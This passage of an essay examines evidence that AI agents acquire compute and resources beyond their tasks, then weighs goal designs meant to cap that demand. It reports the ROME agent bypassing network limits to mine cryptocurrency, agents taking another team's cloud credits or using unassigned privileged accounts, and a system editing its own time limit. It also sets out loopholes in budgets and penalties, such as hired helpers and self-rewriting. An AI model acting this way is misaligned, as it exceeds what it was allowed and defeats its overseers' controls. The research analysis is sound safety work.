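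*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) repeats the time-limit account nearly two years later, but still uses the word "sometimes" and doesn't give a count. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) present 26 surprising episodes, 16 of them new first-hand accounts, from the work of more than 100 researchers. The episodes show that AI systems in many fields find ways around limits their developers thought were firm. Such collections can't show how often this happens, because researchers remember and submit the surprising runs, and nobody collects the thousands in which a system reached its time limit and stopped.

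### Processors used for mining

The most widely reported case of unauthorised computing concerns ROME, a language model that a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba trained to write software and carry out tasks on a computer. The team's technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), is mostly about how they built ROME, but a section on safety describes an urgent meeting early one morning, after Alibaba Cloud's firewall had flagged a burst of security violations from their training servers.

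They first suspected a faulty setting or an intruder. But the alerts recurred at irregular intervals over several runs, and the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with the agent running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the activity itself. It had bypassed limits on its network access and used graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train most AI models, to mine cryptocurrency. The task instructions hadn't asked for any of this.

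The logs are reasonable evidence that an agent did the mining, but the team didn't establish why. They don't give the number of processors, the amount mined or the number of episodes. They trained ROME on more than a million recorded attempts at tasks, so there could have been a handful of mining episodes or thousands. They also don't describe any experiment that changed the rewards or instructions to see whether the mining stopped. It is a little unclear which model was involved, because the team describes the mining in a section about collecting training data, for which they used several models, but attributes it to reinforcement learning.

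News reports went further. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) described an agent that "went rogue and started a side hustle". Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) linked the case to the instrumental convergence thesis. The developers had encouraged that reading by calling the behaviours "instrumental side effects", which could mean either steps towards a goal or by-products of using tools. They also wrote that the behaviours weren't necessary for completing the tasks.

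Mining was an odd way to get compute for the agent's task, because it used up processors that would otherwise have been available for training. It could have earned money for more processors later, but the developers mention no attempt to buy anything. The case therefore differs from the Riemann story, where the machine turns other resources into compute, because this agent took compute and turned it into something else.

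Imitation is another possible explanation. Criminals who break into servers often use them to mine cryptocurrency, so a model trained on code and technical text has probably seen many examples. Reinforcement learning could then have accidentally strengthened the habit. If an agent mined coins and also passed its task's tests, training might have rewarded everything it did in that episode, including the mining. Nobody has shown that this happened, but it would explain the mining without assuming that the model planned to acquire resources.

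### Another team's credits

Controlled tests can show things that incident reports can't, because researchers can change one thing at a time. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office tasks in a simulated workspace. Each task had an approved procedure and a shortcut. In one, the agent had to submit a GPU job before a deadline and could do so through a more privileged account that wasn't assigned to it. In another, a team was about to run out of cloud credits, and the agent could take some from a different team without the finance department's approval.

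Each model tried each task three times in each of eight versions, which makes 1,680 attempts. Programs then inspected the files and services to see whether the agent had used the shortcut, rather than relying on the agent's account of its work. After two corrections by hand, agents had used the shortcut in 86 attempts, or 5.1 per cent. In the baseline version, the policy banned the shortcut and the approved procedure worked. The table shows how the other versions differed. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report most of these results as changes in percentage points, from which the counts can be calculated.

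| Version | Shortcuts in 210 attempts |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 4 |
| Somebody was watching | 6 |
| The policy was vague | 14 |
| Success was critical | 4 |
| Success was critical, with an existential threat added | 3 |
| The policy allowed the shortcut | 17 |
| The policy allowed the shortcut, but it was useless | 1 |
| The approved procedure didn't work | 37 |

This is better evidence for instrumental behaviour than the ROME case. Agents used the shortcut most often when they couldn't finish without it, and almost never when it wouldn't help. Telling them the task was very important made no difference. A review of the 86 cases found that the shortcut served the assigned task in 83 of them. In 78 of these, the model had explained the connection in its own words, and in 74 it had tried the approved procedure first. Three language models did most of the review, and nobody has systematically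 checked their classifications against human judgements.

The total of 86 slightly overstates the misconduct, because 18 of the shortcuts came from the two versions in which the policy allowed them. Two of Google's Gemini models produced 57 of the 86 cases, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced none. But each model had only 21 attempts in which the approved procedure didn't work, so a model that used the shortcut 13 per cent of the time in that situation would still have about a one in twenty chance of never using it in all 21.

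Three tasks, including the one about credits, accounted for 73 of the cases. The GPU task and three others accounted for the remaining 13, out of 960 attempts. The test therefore provides more evidence about agents that take money for computing than about agents that take processors.

In one version of the credits task, the approved measures left the team 500 credits short. GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, transferred 500 credits from the other team and wrote that the finance department would sort out the accounts later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Neither model behaved like the proof machine. GPT-5.5 accepted failure, and GLM-5.1 took only the credits it needed, whereas a maximiser might have taken extra in case of another shortfall.

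Plain instructions reduced the behaviour. In a small follow-up on the three most affected tasks, the two Gemini models used the shortcut in 13 of 18 attempts when the approved procedure didn't work, and in 4 of 18 when they were reminded to report problems instead of breaking the policy. A maximiser would have ignored the reminder unless obeying it raised its score.

### Work that nobody assigned

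Azarm and colleagues looked for a wider range of behaviour, testing whether agents would gather resources, privileges or information that their jobs didn't require. Seven models each did a series of ten jobs ten times under each of four versions of the instructions, making 2,800 jobs in total. A language model judged the records and flagged 51 jobs. Human reviewers agreed with 40 of those flags, or 1.4 per cent of all jobs. Before the reviewers' corrections, the average score for acquiring resources was 0.87 per cent.

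The corrected rate ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of Gemini's cases look more like misunderstandings of the assignment than attempts to gain compute. The model could see the names of later jobs in the queue. After finishing one job, it sometimes began the next without waiting for instructions, guessing from the name what the job involved, and so used more compute than its assignment needed.

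Threatening to shut the models down if they failed too many tests didn't increase the flags. The judge flagged 1 per cent of jobs with the threat alone and 2 per cent with the plain instructions. Flags varied more with the length of the job, rising from 1.0 per cent of jobs that took five turns or fewer to 8.7 per cent of those that took 16 to 20. Part of this rise may come from Gemini's confusion, which could get worse as a conversation grows. But if flags with other causes also become more common in longer jobs, tests with short tasks will underestimate what happens when agents work for days.

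An agent with a 1.4 per cent chance of such an incident on each job would have about a three in four chance of at least one incident in 100 jobs, if the jobs were independent. Most incidents would be minor, such as starting the next job without being asked.

The judge could detect blatant cases, flagging all 40 runs in which Azarm and colleagues explicitly told a model to acquire privileges and expand its role. It is harder to know how many subtle cases it missed, because people checked only a sample of the 2,749 jobs it had cleared.

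### Prompts that invite the answer

Rates are much higher in some tests, but in these the model often responds to a written scenario instead of carrying out a task. InstrumentalEval, which Yufei He and colleagues published in 2025, contains 76 scenarios on themes such as avoiding shutdown and self-replication. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) uses it to measure how much a short addition to the prompt changes the answers of several Qwen3 models.

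One addition told the 30-billion-parameter Instruct model to put its objective first and keep control of the resources it needed. Another language model classified 81.69 per cent of the resulting answers as instrumental behaviour. The figure was 2.82 per cent with the other addition, which told the model to be transparent and to accept being overruled. These percentages correspond to 58 and two of 71 answers.

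Hoscilowicz doesn't report a version with neither addition, so we can't tell what the models would do unprompted. But the results show that a headline rate from this kind of test may depend mostly on the test's wording. The scenarios also measure only what a model writes, which is weak evidence of what it would do.

A scenario about an AI that faces shutdown also resembles a lot of fiction. Language models learn from text that includes HAL, the paperclip maximiser and probably the Riemann story itself, so a model may continue the scenario as if it were writing a story. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues list role-play and associations from training among the reasons earlier tests are hard to interpret. They also point to a well-known finding that models resisted being switched off. Later researchers traced much of that resistance to ambiguous instructions.

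The tasks avoid dramatic settings, and only 11 of the 1,680 records contain clear signs that the model suspected a test. Imitation alone also doesn't easily explain why agents used a permitted shortcut 17 times when it was useful and once when it wasn't. Fiction may still influence what an agent does when it is stuck. Even if an agent transfers real credits because it is imitating a fictional computer, the other team still loses them.

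### When enough isn't enough

Whether a model keeps seeking more of something after it has enough is a separate question from whether it will break a rule to get it. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) used simple simulations based on ideas from biology and economics to test whether language models show the runaway maximising that earlier writers expected from agents trained by reinforcement learning. Biological needs are a useful test because many of them have a right amount. Drinking helps until the body has enough water, but drinking more does no good and can do harm.

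They report failures in which models drift into maximising one quantity, treating a capped goal as if it had no cap. If agents often do this over long tasks, a well-chosen limit in the instructions may not be enough, because an agent could respect it at first and later lose track of it.

The models in these simulations weren't trying to acquire computers, so the results bear on only one part of the Riemann argument. The results could also come from simple repetition, since a model that has collected water twenty times may collect it again because the conversation is full of examples of collecting water. Researchers could test this by changing the rules halfway through so that a different action brought in more water. A maximiser would switch to the new action, while a model only repeating itself would probably continue with the old one.

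## Can a goal be written so that its demand for computation ends?

A designer can write such a goal in several ways, and each would stop the proof machine under some conditions. The machine could lose points for the compute it uses, work within a fixed compute limit, accept any plan that is good enough, choose at random among good plans, or lose points for gaining power. Most of these methods require someone to choose a number, and a bad choice can still allow a disaster.

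### A price on compute

As before, a proof scores 1, and the machine now loses *k* points for every gigawatt-year it uses. It then picks the amount of compute *C* that maximises

P(*C*) − *kC*

The machine stops where one more gigawatt-year would add exactly *k* to its chance of a proof. On the illustrative curve used earlier, the added chance is 0.1 × (1 + *C*)^(−1.1), with *C* in gigawatt-years, so the best amount is

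*C* = (0.1/*k*)^(1/1.1) − 1

| Price per gigawatt-year (*k*) | Best amount (gigawatt-years) | Chance of a proof | The same energy, if used within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 19% | Seven sites the size of New Carlisle |
| 0.001 | 65 | 34% | About an eighth of US electricity use |
| 0.0001 | 530 | 47% | More than all US electricity use |
| 0.000001 | 35,000 | 65% | About ten times the world's electricity output |

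Cutting the penalty on compute to a tenth lets the machine use about eight times as much. The penalty sets an exchange rate between compute and proofs. At 0.001 per gigawatt-year, a proof is worth 1,000 gigawatt-years, or about $880 billion of electricity at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. Few people would pay that much for a proof, even though 0.001 looks like a sensible small number.

If the designer values a proof at $1 million, the amount of the Clay prize, the goal should deduct about 880 points per gigawatt-year, and the machine would never start on this curve. That is the correct decision, because $1 million of electricity would buy only a 0.01 per cent chance of a proof.

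A fixed penalty for each gigawatt-year of electricity also leaves out what other people lose. Suppose the first 50 gigawatt-years come from spare power stations and the rest are taken from hospitals and water pumps. With a fixed penalty of 0.0001 per gigawatt-year, the machine stops at 530 gigawatt-years, 480 of which people needed. If the penalty rises to 0.01 after the first 50, the machine stops there, because the next gigawatt-year would add only about 0.0013 to its chance of a proof.

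It is hard to know in advance what others would lose, so a designer who isn't sure how large to make the penalty for computation should choose one that is probably too large. People may not get their proof if the penalty is too large, but they may lose their electricity or their lives if it is too small.

Even a perfectly set penalty on computation doesn't account for a plan's other harms. If two plans each use 40 gigawatt-years and one of them poisons a river, the machine's penalty is the same for both. The penalty also has to be subtracted from the machine's score, because a bill in dollars wouldn't restrain a machine that could steal the electricity.

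### Computing only while it pays

The same idea gives a general rule for when to stop thinking, which Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out in 1991. De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, restate it as a formula for the value of a computation:

value = expected score of the best action after computing − expected score of the best action now − cost

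An agent should run the computation with the highest value, and stop thinking and act when none has a value above zero.

Suppose a machine has to answer "true" or "false", scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and is 80 per cent sure that the answer is "true". A calculation that would settle the question raises the expected score from 0.8 to 1, so it is worth running if the penalty for running it is less than 0.2. A calculation that would leave the machine either 70 or 90 per cent sure is not worth running even without a penalty, because the machine would answer "true" in both cases.

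A machine that applies the rule to one computation at a time can stop too early. If a proof requires checking a thousand cases, checking any one of them achieves nothing by itself, so the machine would never begin. It needs to compare whole plans instead, which also takes compute.

De Sabbata and his co-authors used a version of the rule to train three small language models. For each question, a model wrote four chains of reasoning. Each chain earned points for making the correct answer more probable and lost points for its length, and the model then trained on the chain with the highest score. These models wrote 20 to 27 per cent fewer tokens than models trained by a similar method without a length penalty, and were about as accurate.

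The charge was proportional to the logarithm of the number of tokens, so going from 100 tokens to 200 added as much to the charge as going from a million to two million. This is reasonable for a model that can't acquire hardware, but it would be dangerous for the proof machine. With a charge of 0.05 × ln(1 + *C*), the machine would stop at about 1,000 gigawatt-years. If the designer halved the coefficient to 0.025, the machine would stop at about a million.

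### A fixed budget

A budget avoids the need for an exchange rate. The designer limits the search to one gigawatt-year, and can enforce this limit from outside or write it into the goal.

Most limits on current AI systems are external. Developers can set a maximum number of tokens for a model's reply, and the server ends the reply at that number. They can also cap money and working time, as Epoch did in the Erdős test. These limits work only if they are enforced reliably. A pricing error let agents in that test overspend, and Sakana's research system tried to edit its own time limit.

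An outside limit leaves the proof machine's goal unchanged. The machine would still gain from more compute, so it would have a reason to look for a way around the limit. If the budget is part of the goal, the machine scores 1 only if it finds a proof and has used no more than one gigawatt-year, and it scores 0 if it breaks the limit.

The machine could still doubt whether it had stayed within the budget, just as it could doubt its proof. But as long as checking the meter that tracks its compute use draws on the same budget, this doubt gives the machine no reason to turn the planet into computers. It could give the machine a reason to use other resources, such as money or land, to protect the meter.

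Outside help is a more serious loophole. A machine with a small computing budget could persuade ten companies to run parts of the search. If the budget counts only the machine's own processors, this uses almost none of it. If it counts all computation that results from the machine's actions, publishing a partial result could exceed the budget, because mathematicians would use their computers to study the result. A middle option is to count only the help the machine deliberately arranges, but then somebody has to determine what the machine intended.

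A budget of $300 for each task doesn't limit total spending if the machine can start new tasks, or if every copy of it gets its own $300. The designer has to set one budget for everything the machine starts.

It makes sense to use both a budget in the goal and an outside limit. The budget removes most of the reason to break the outside limit, and the outside limit still works if the designer has written the goal badly. Discounting later rewards or shortening the planning horizon also makes a long expansion less attractive. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) favours short horizons because they needn't reduce performance on short tasks.

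### Settling for good enough

A *satisficer* accepts any plan whose expected score meets a set threshold. On the illustrative curve, about 1,000 gigawatt-years give a 50 per cent chance of a proof, so a satisficer with a threshold of 50 per cent could stop there. But a plan that uses the Sun's full output for a year gives a 98 per cent chance, which also meets the threshold. As Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence*, a satisficer can therefore choose the same plan as a maximiser.

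In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong argues that a satisficer able to rewrite its own program might turn itself into a maximiser. A maximiser's expected score is at least as high as the satisficer's, so if the satisficer has an acceptable plan, becoming a maximiser is generally acceptable too. When the plan is complicated and the program is simple to rewrite, rewriting it may be the easiest way to pass the satisficer's threshold.

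A reader called BruceyB replied with a case in which a satisficer can reach its threshold only by rewriting itself as a maximiser. The satisficer wants an expected nine paperclips and enters a game that starts with a coin toss. If it loses the toss, it gets eight. If it wins, it can take nine, or refuse them and get ten. A satisficer would take the nine, so before the toss it expects only 8.5. If it becomes a maximiser before the toss, it will hold out for ten, which raises the expected number to nine.

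A satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to change, as other readers objected, but nothing stops it from changing either, because the rule doesn't rank the acceptable plans. Armstrong tried adding a requirement that the expected score never later fall below the threshold. He found that the satisficer could then switch itself off as soon as it passed the threshold, since it would never receive any evidence that lowered its estimate.

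A more promising repair is to make the satisficer choose the acceptable plan that uses the least compute. With a threshold of 50 per cent, it would use about 1,000 gigawatt-years and stop. With a threshold of 95 per cent, it would need about ten trillion gigawatt-years, equal to the Sun's full output for 14 minutes. Nobody knows how the chance of solving an open problem actually rises with compute, so a designer can't tell which thresholds are safe. The repair also needs a limit on compute or a penalty for using it, so that the machine gives up if every acceptable plan would use too much.

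Another way to moderate an AI's demands is to make extra resources less valuable to it. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends training AIs to have diminishing marginal utility in resources such as money and compute. Suppose an AI values resources in proportion to their amount and has a 50 per cent chance of seizing the whole universe. People would have to offer it more than half the universe to stop it from trying. If a million dollars instead gave the AI 90 per cent of its maximum utility, it would prefer the million to any attempt with less than a 90 per cent chance of success.

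This discourages dangerous gambles but not safe gains. The proof machine already gets steeply diminishing returns from compute, yet it would still take the Sun's full output if it could do so without risk.

### Tasks with limits on every side

A threshold works better as one part of a carefully limited job. On Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky and others explained ideas in AI safety, the entry *Task (AI goal)* defines a *task* as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. The goal "Make as many paperclips as possible" has none of these limits.

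The entry returns to the enchanted broom, which now scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 per cent full by one o'clock. This goal concerns one place and one period, and a few buckets should be enough to meet it. But a maximiser would still have a reason to keep adding buckets, because each one makes it slightly surer that the cauldron is full enough.

Arbital's solution is to have the broom accept any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95, so there is no longer an endless series of plans that each count as better than the last. But this rule still allows the broom to flood the workshop, since that plan also meets the threshold, or to destroy the world after one o'clock, because nothing that happens after then affects its score.

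The proof machine might be given the task, "Using only the computers in this building, look for a proof until Friday, then report what you have." This task doesn't require a particular chance of success, so failure is acceptable. The machine would still need an instruction to end every program it had started, including those running elsewhere. Arbital's *Limited AGI* extends the idea of a bounded task to every part of the system, each of which should attempt only a bounded amount.

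Nobody has a complete method for building a machine whose demand for computation ends. Yudkowsky (2016) illustrates the difficulty in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* with an AI that should paint all cars pink without filling the reachable universe with pink cars. Arbital's *Other-izing* calls for a better way to choose than maximising or satisficing, one that suits an agent with limited resources and that the agent preferably has no reason to replace.

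### Choosing at random among good plans

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed one such method, the *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the contrasting example of a maximiser whose only goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a *base distribution*, a list of possible actions with a probability for each. These probabilities might describe what people would do in the same position. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top-ranked actions that make up a fraction *q* of the total probability, and picks one of them at random in proportion to their original probabilities.

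Suppose mathematicians are equally likely to follow any of 1,000 research plans. The plan with the best chance of producing a proof is to seize the world's power stations.

| Agent | Plans it chooses among | Chance that it seizes the power stations |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator (*q* = 1) | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 | 100 | 1% |
| Quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 | 10 | 10% |
| Maximiser | 1 | 100% |

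In general, a quantilizer is never more than 1/*q* times as likely to take an action as the base distribution is. It follows that for any kind of harm,

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm from the base distribution

The designer doesn't have to know which actions are harmful or how to measure the harm. The formula can use compute in place of harm. If people would use an average of 0.06 gigawatt-years on the problem, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would use at most 0.6 gigawatt-years on average. This limit holds even if its score rewards compute without end.

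The bound is useful only if the base distribution is already very safe. Suppose seizing the power stations would kill eight billion people. If the base distribution gives that plan a probability of one in a thousand, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 could cause as many as 80 million expected deaths. If the probability is one in a trillion, the maximum is 0.08 expected deaths. Repeated decisions add to the risk.

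*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing with taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The random choice is very likely safe, whereas hard optimisation might pick the rotten one. The paper also raises the question of where a trusted heap would come from. Human behaviour is the obvious source, but people don't usually control equipment that could rebuild a solar system, so records of their behaviour are little evidence of what they would do with it.

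The same bound limits success. If people have a one in a million chance of proving a theorem, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 that chooses among their plans has at most a one in 100,000 chance. A smaller *q* raises the limits on success and harm by the same factor. This is a disadvantage for a machine meant to do what no person has managed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* rejects limits on the amount of optimisation for a similar reason, which is that they would probably restrict an agent's planning everywhere and reduce its performance too much to be worthwhile.

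*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that quantilizers give the best guarantee when the score leaves out possible harms but not large benefits. If the score also leaves out large benefits, quantilizers give no guarantee, and imitating people is safer.

Carey then tested quantilizers in three games with misleading scores. In one, a car earned points for being far to the right, although the real aim was to reach the finishing line quickly. In another, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and the optimiser made it lean until it fell over. In the third, a pinball player could score without limit by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want.

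The quantilizers beat the optimiser on the real aim in all three games. The strictest quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation of human players in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those was pinball, the only game in which the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey suggests that practice might differ from theory because the programs learned from samples of human play and because they copied even the selected samples imperfectly.

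*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers among the agents its theorems cover. This is consistent with the bound on harm, because if most actions in the base distribution involve gaining power, a random choice among the best actions will often involve it too.

### A penalty for gaining power

The remaining proposal charges the machine for its effect on the world. In his thesis, Turner developed *attainable utility preservation*, which penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve other goals. The designer picks some extra goals, which can be random. For each possible action, the agent compares how well it could achieve each extra goal after acting with how well it could do so after doing nothing. Its score becomes

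reward for the action − *λ* × average size of these changes

where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The agent doesn't pursue the extra goals. They serve to measure how much power an action gains or loses.

Suppose the proof machine has two plans. Using its present computers gives a 35 per cent chance of a proof and changes its other abilities by 0.01 on average. Seizing the power stations gives a 75 per cent chance and changes them by 0.6. If the penalty's weight, *λ*, is 1, the plans score 0.34 and 0.15, and the machine leaves the power stations alone. If *λ* is 0.5, they score 0.345 and 0.45, and it seizes them. Like a penalty on compute, this penalty doesn't prevent the disaster if it is too small.

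The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, so it would apply to a machine that acquired a new data centre, which would make most goals easier to achieve. Counting gains also matters for shutdown. In Turner's tests, an agent penalised only for losses disabled its off-switch, because staying on didn't reduce its ability to do anything.

Turner first tested the method in five small grid worlds. An agent had to reach its goal without doing things like pushing a crate into a corner or bumping into a person. The full version passed all five tests. A simpler version that learned by trial and error disabled its off-switch, unless the penalty was so strong that the agent never completed its task in the other worlds. As few as five random extra goals were enough to prevent damage that the designer hadn't listed.

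He and his colleagues then used SafeLife, a much larger game in which patterns of cells grow, die and disturb one another. The table compares their agent with a standard one without a penalty. Side effects here mean damage to green patterns, which did not count toward the agent's score.

| Task | Reward compared with the standard agent | Side effects compared with the standard agent |
|---|---|---|
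| Build patterns | Slightly higher | 28% |
| Build patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove patterns | About the same | About 75% |

A single extra goal was enough to limit the damage in these tests. A cruder agent, which lost points for any difference from the starting state, did less damage than Turner's agent in two of the four tasks. But it earned less reward, and when new cells appeared at random it usually earned none. When Turner and his colleagues raised the penalty on their own agent far enough, it stopped moving.

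These agents did less damage to their surroundings in the tests, but none of them could buy or build computers, so the tests don't show that they would demand less compute. Turner doesn't claim that his method reliably prevents an AI from seeking power.

Helpers are a problem here too, because the penalty measures only what the machine itself could achieve. The machine could build a helper that took no orders from it, seized the power stations and worked on the proof. The machine's own abilities might hardly change, so the penalty might stay small. A designer could also penalize changes in what people can achieve, but would then have to estimate those changes for everyone the plan affects.
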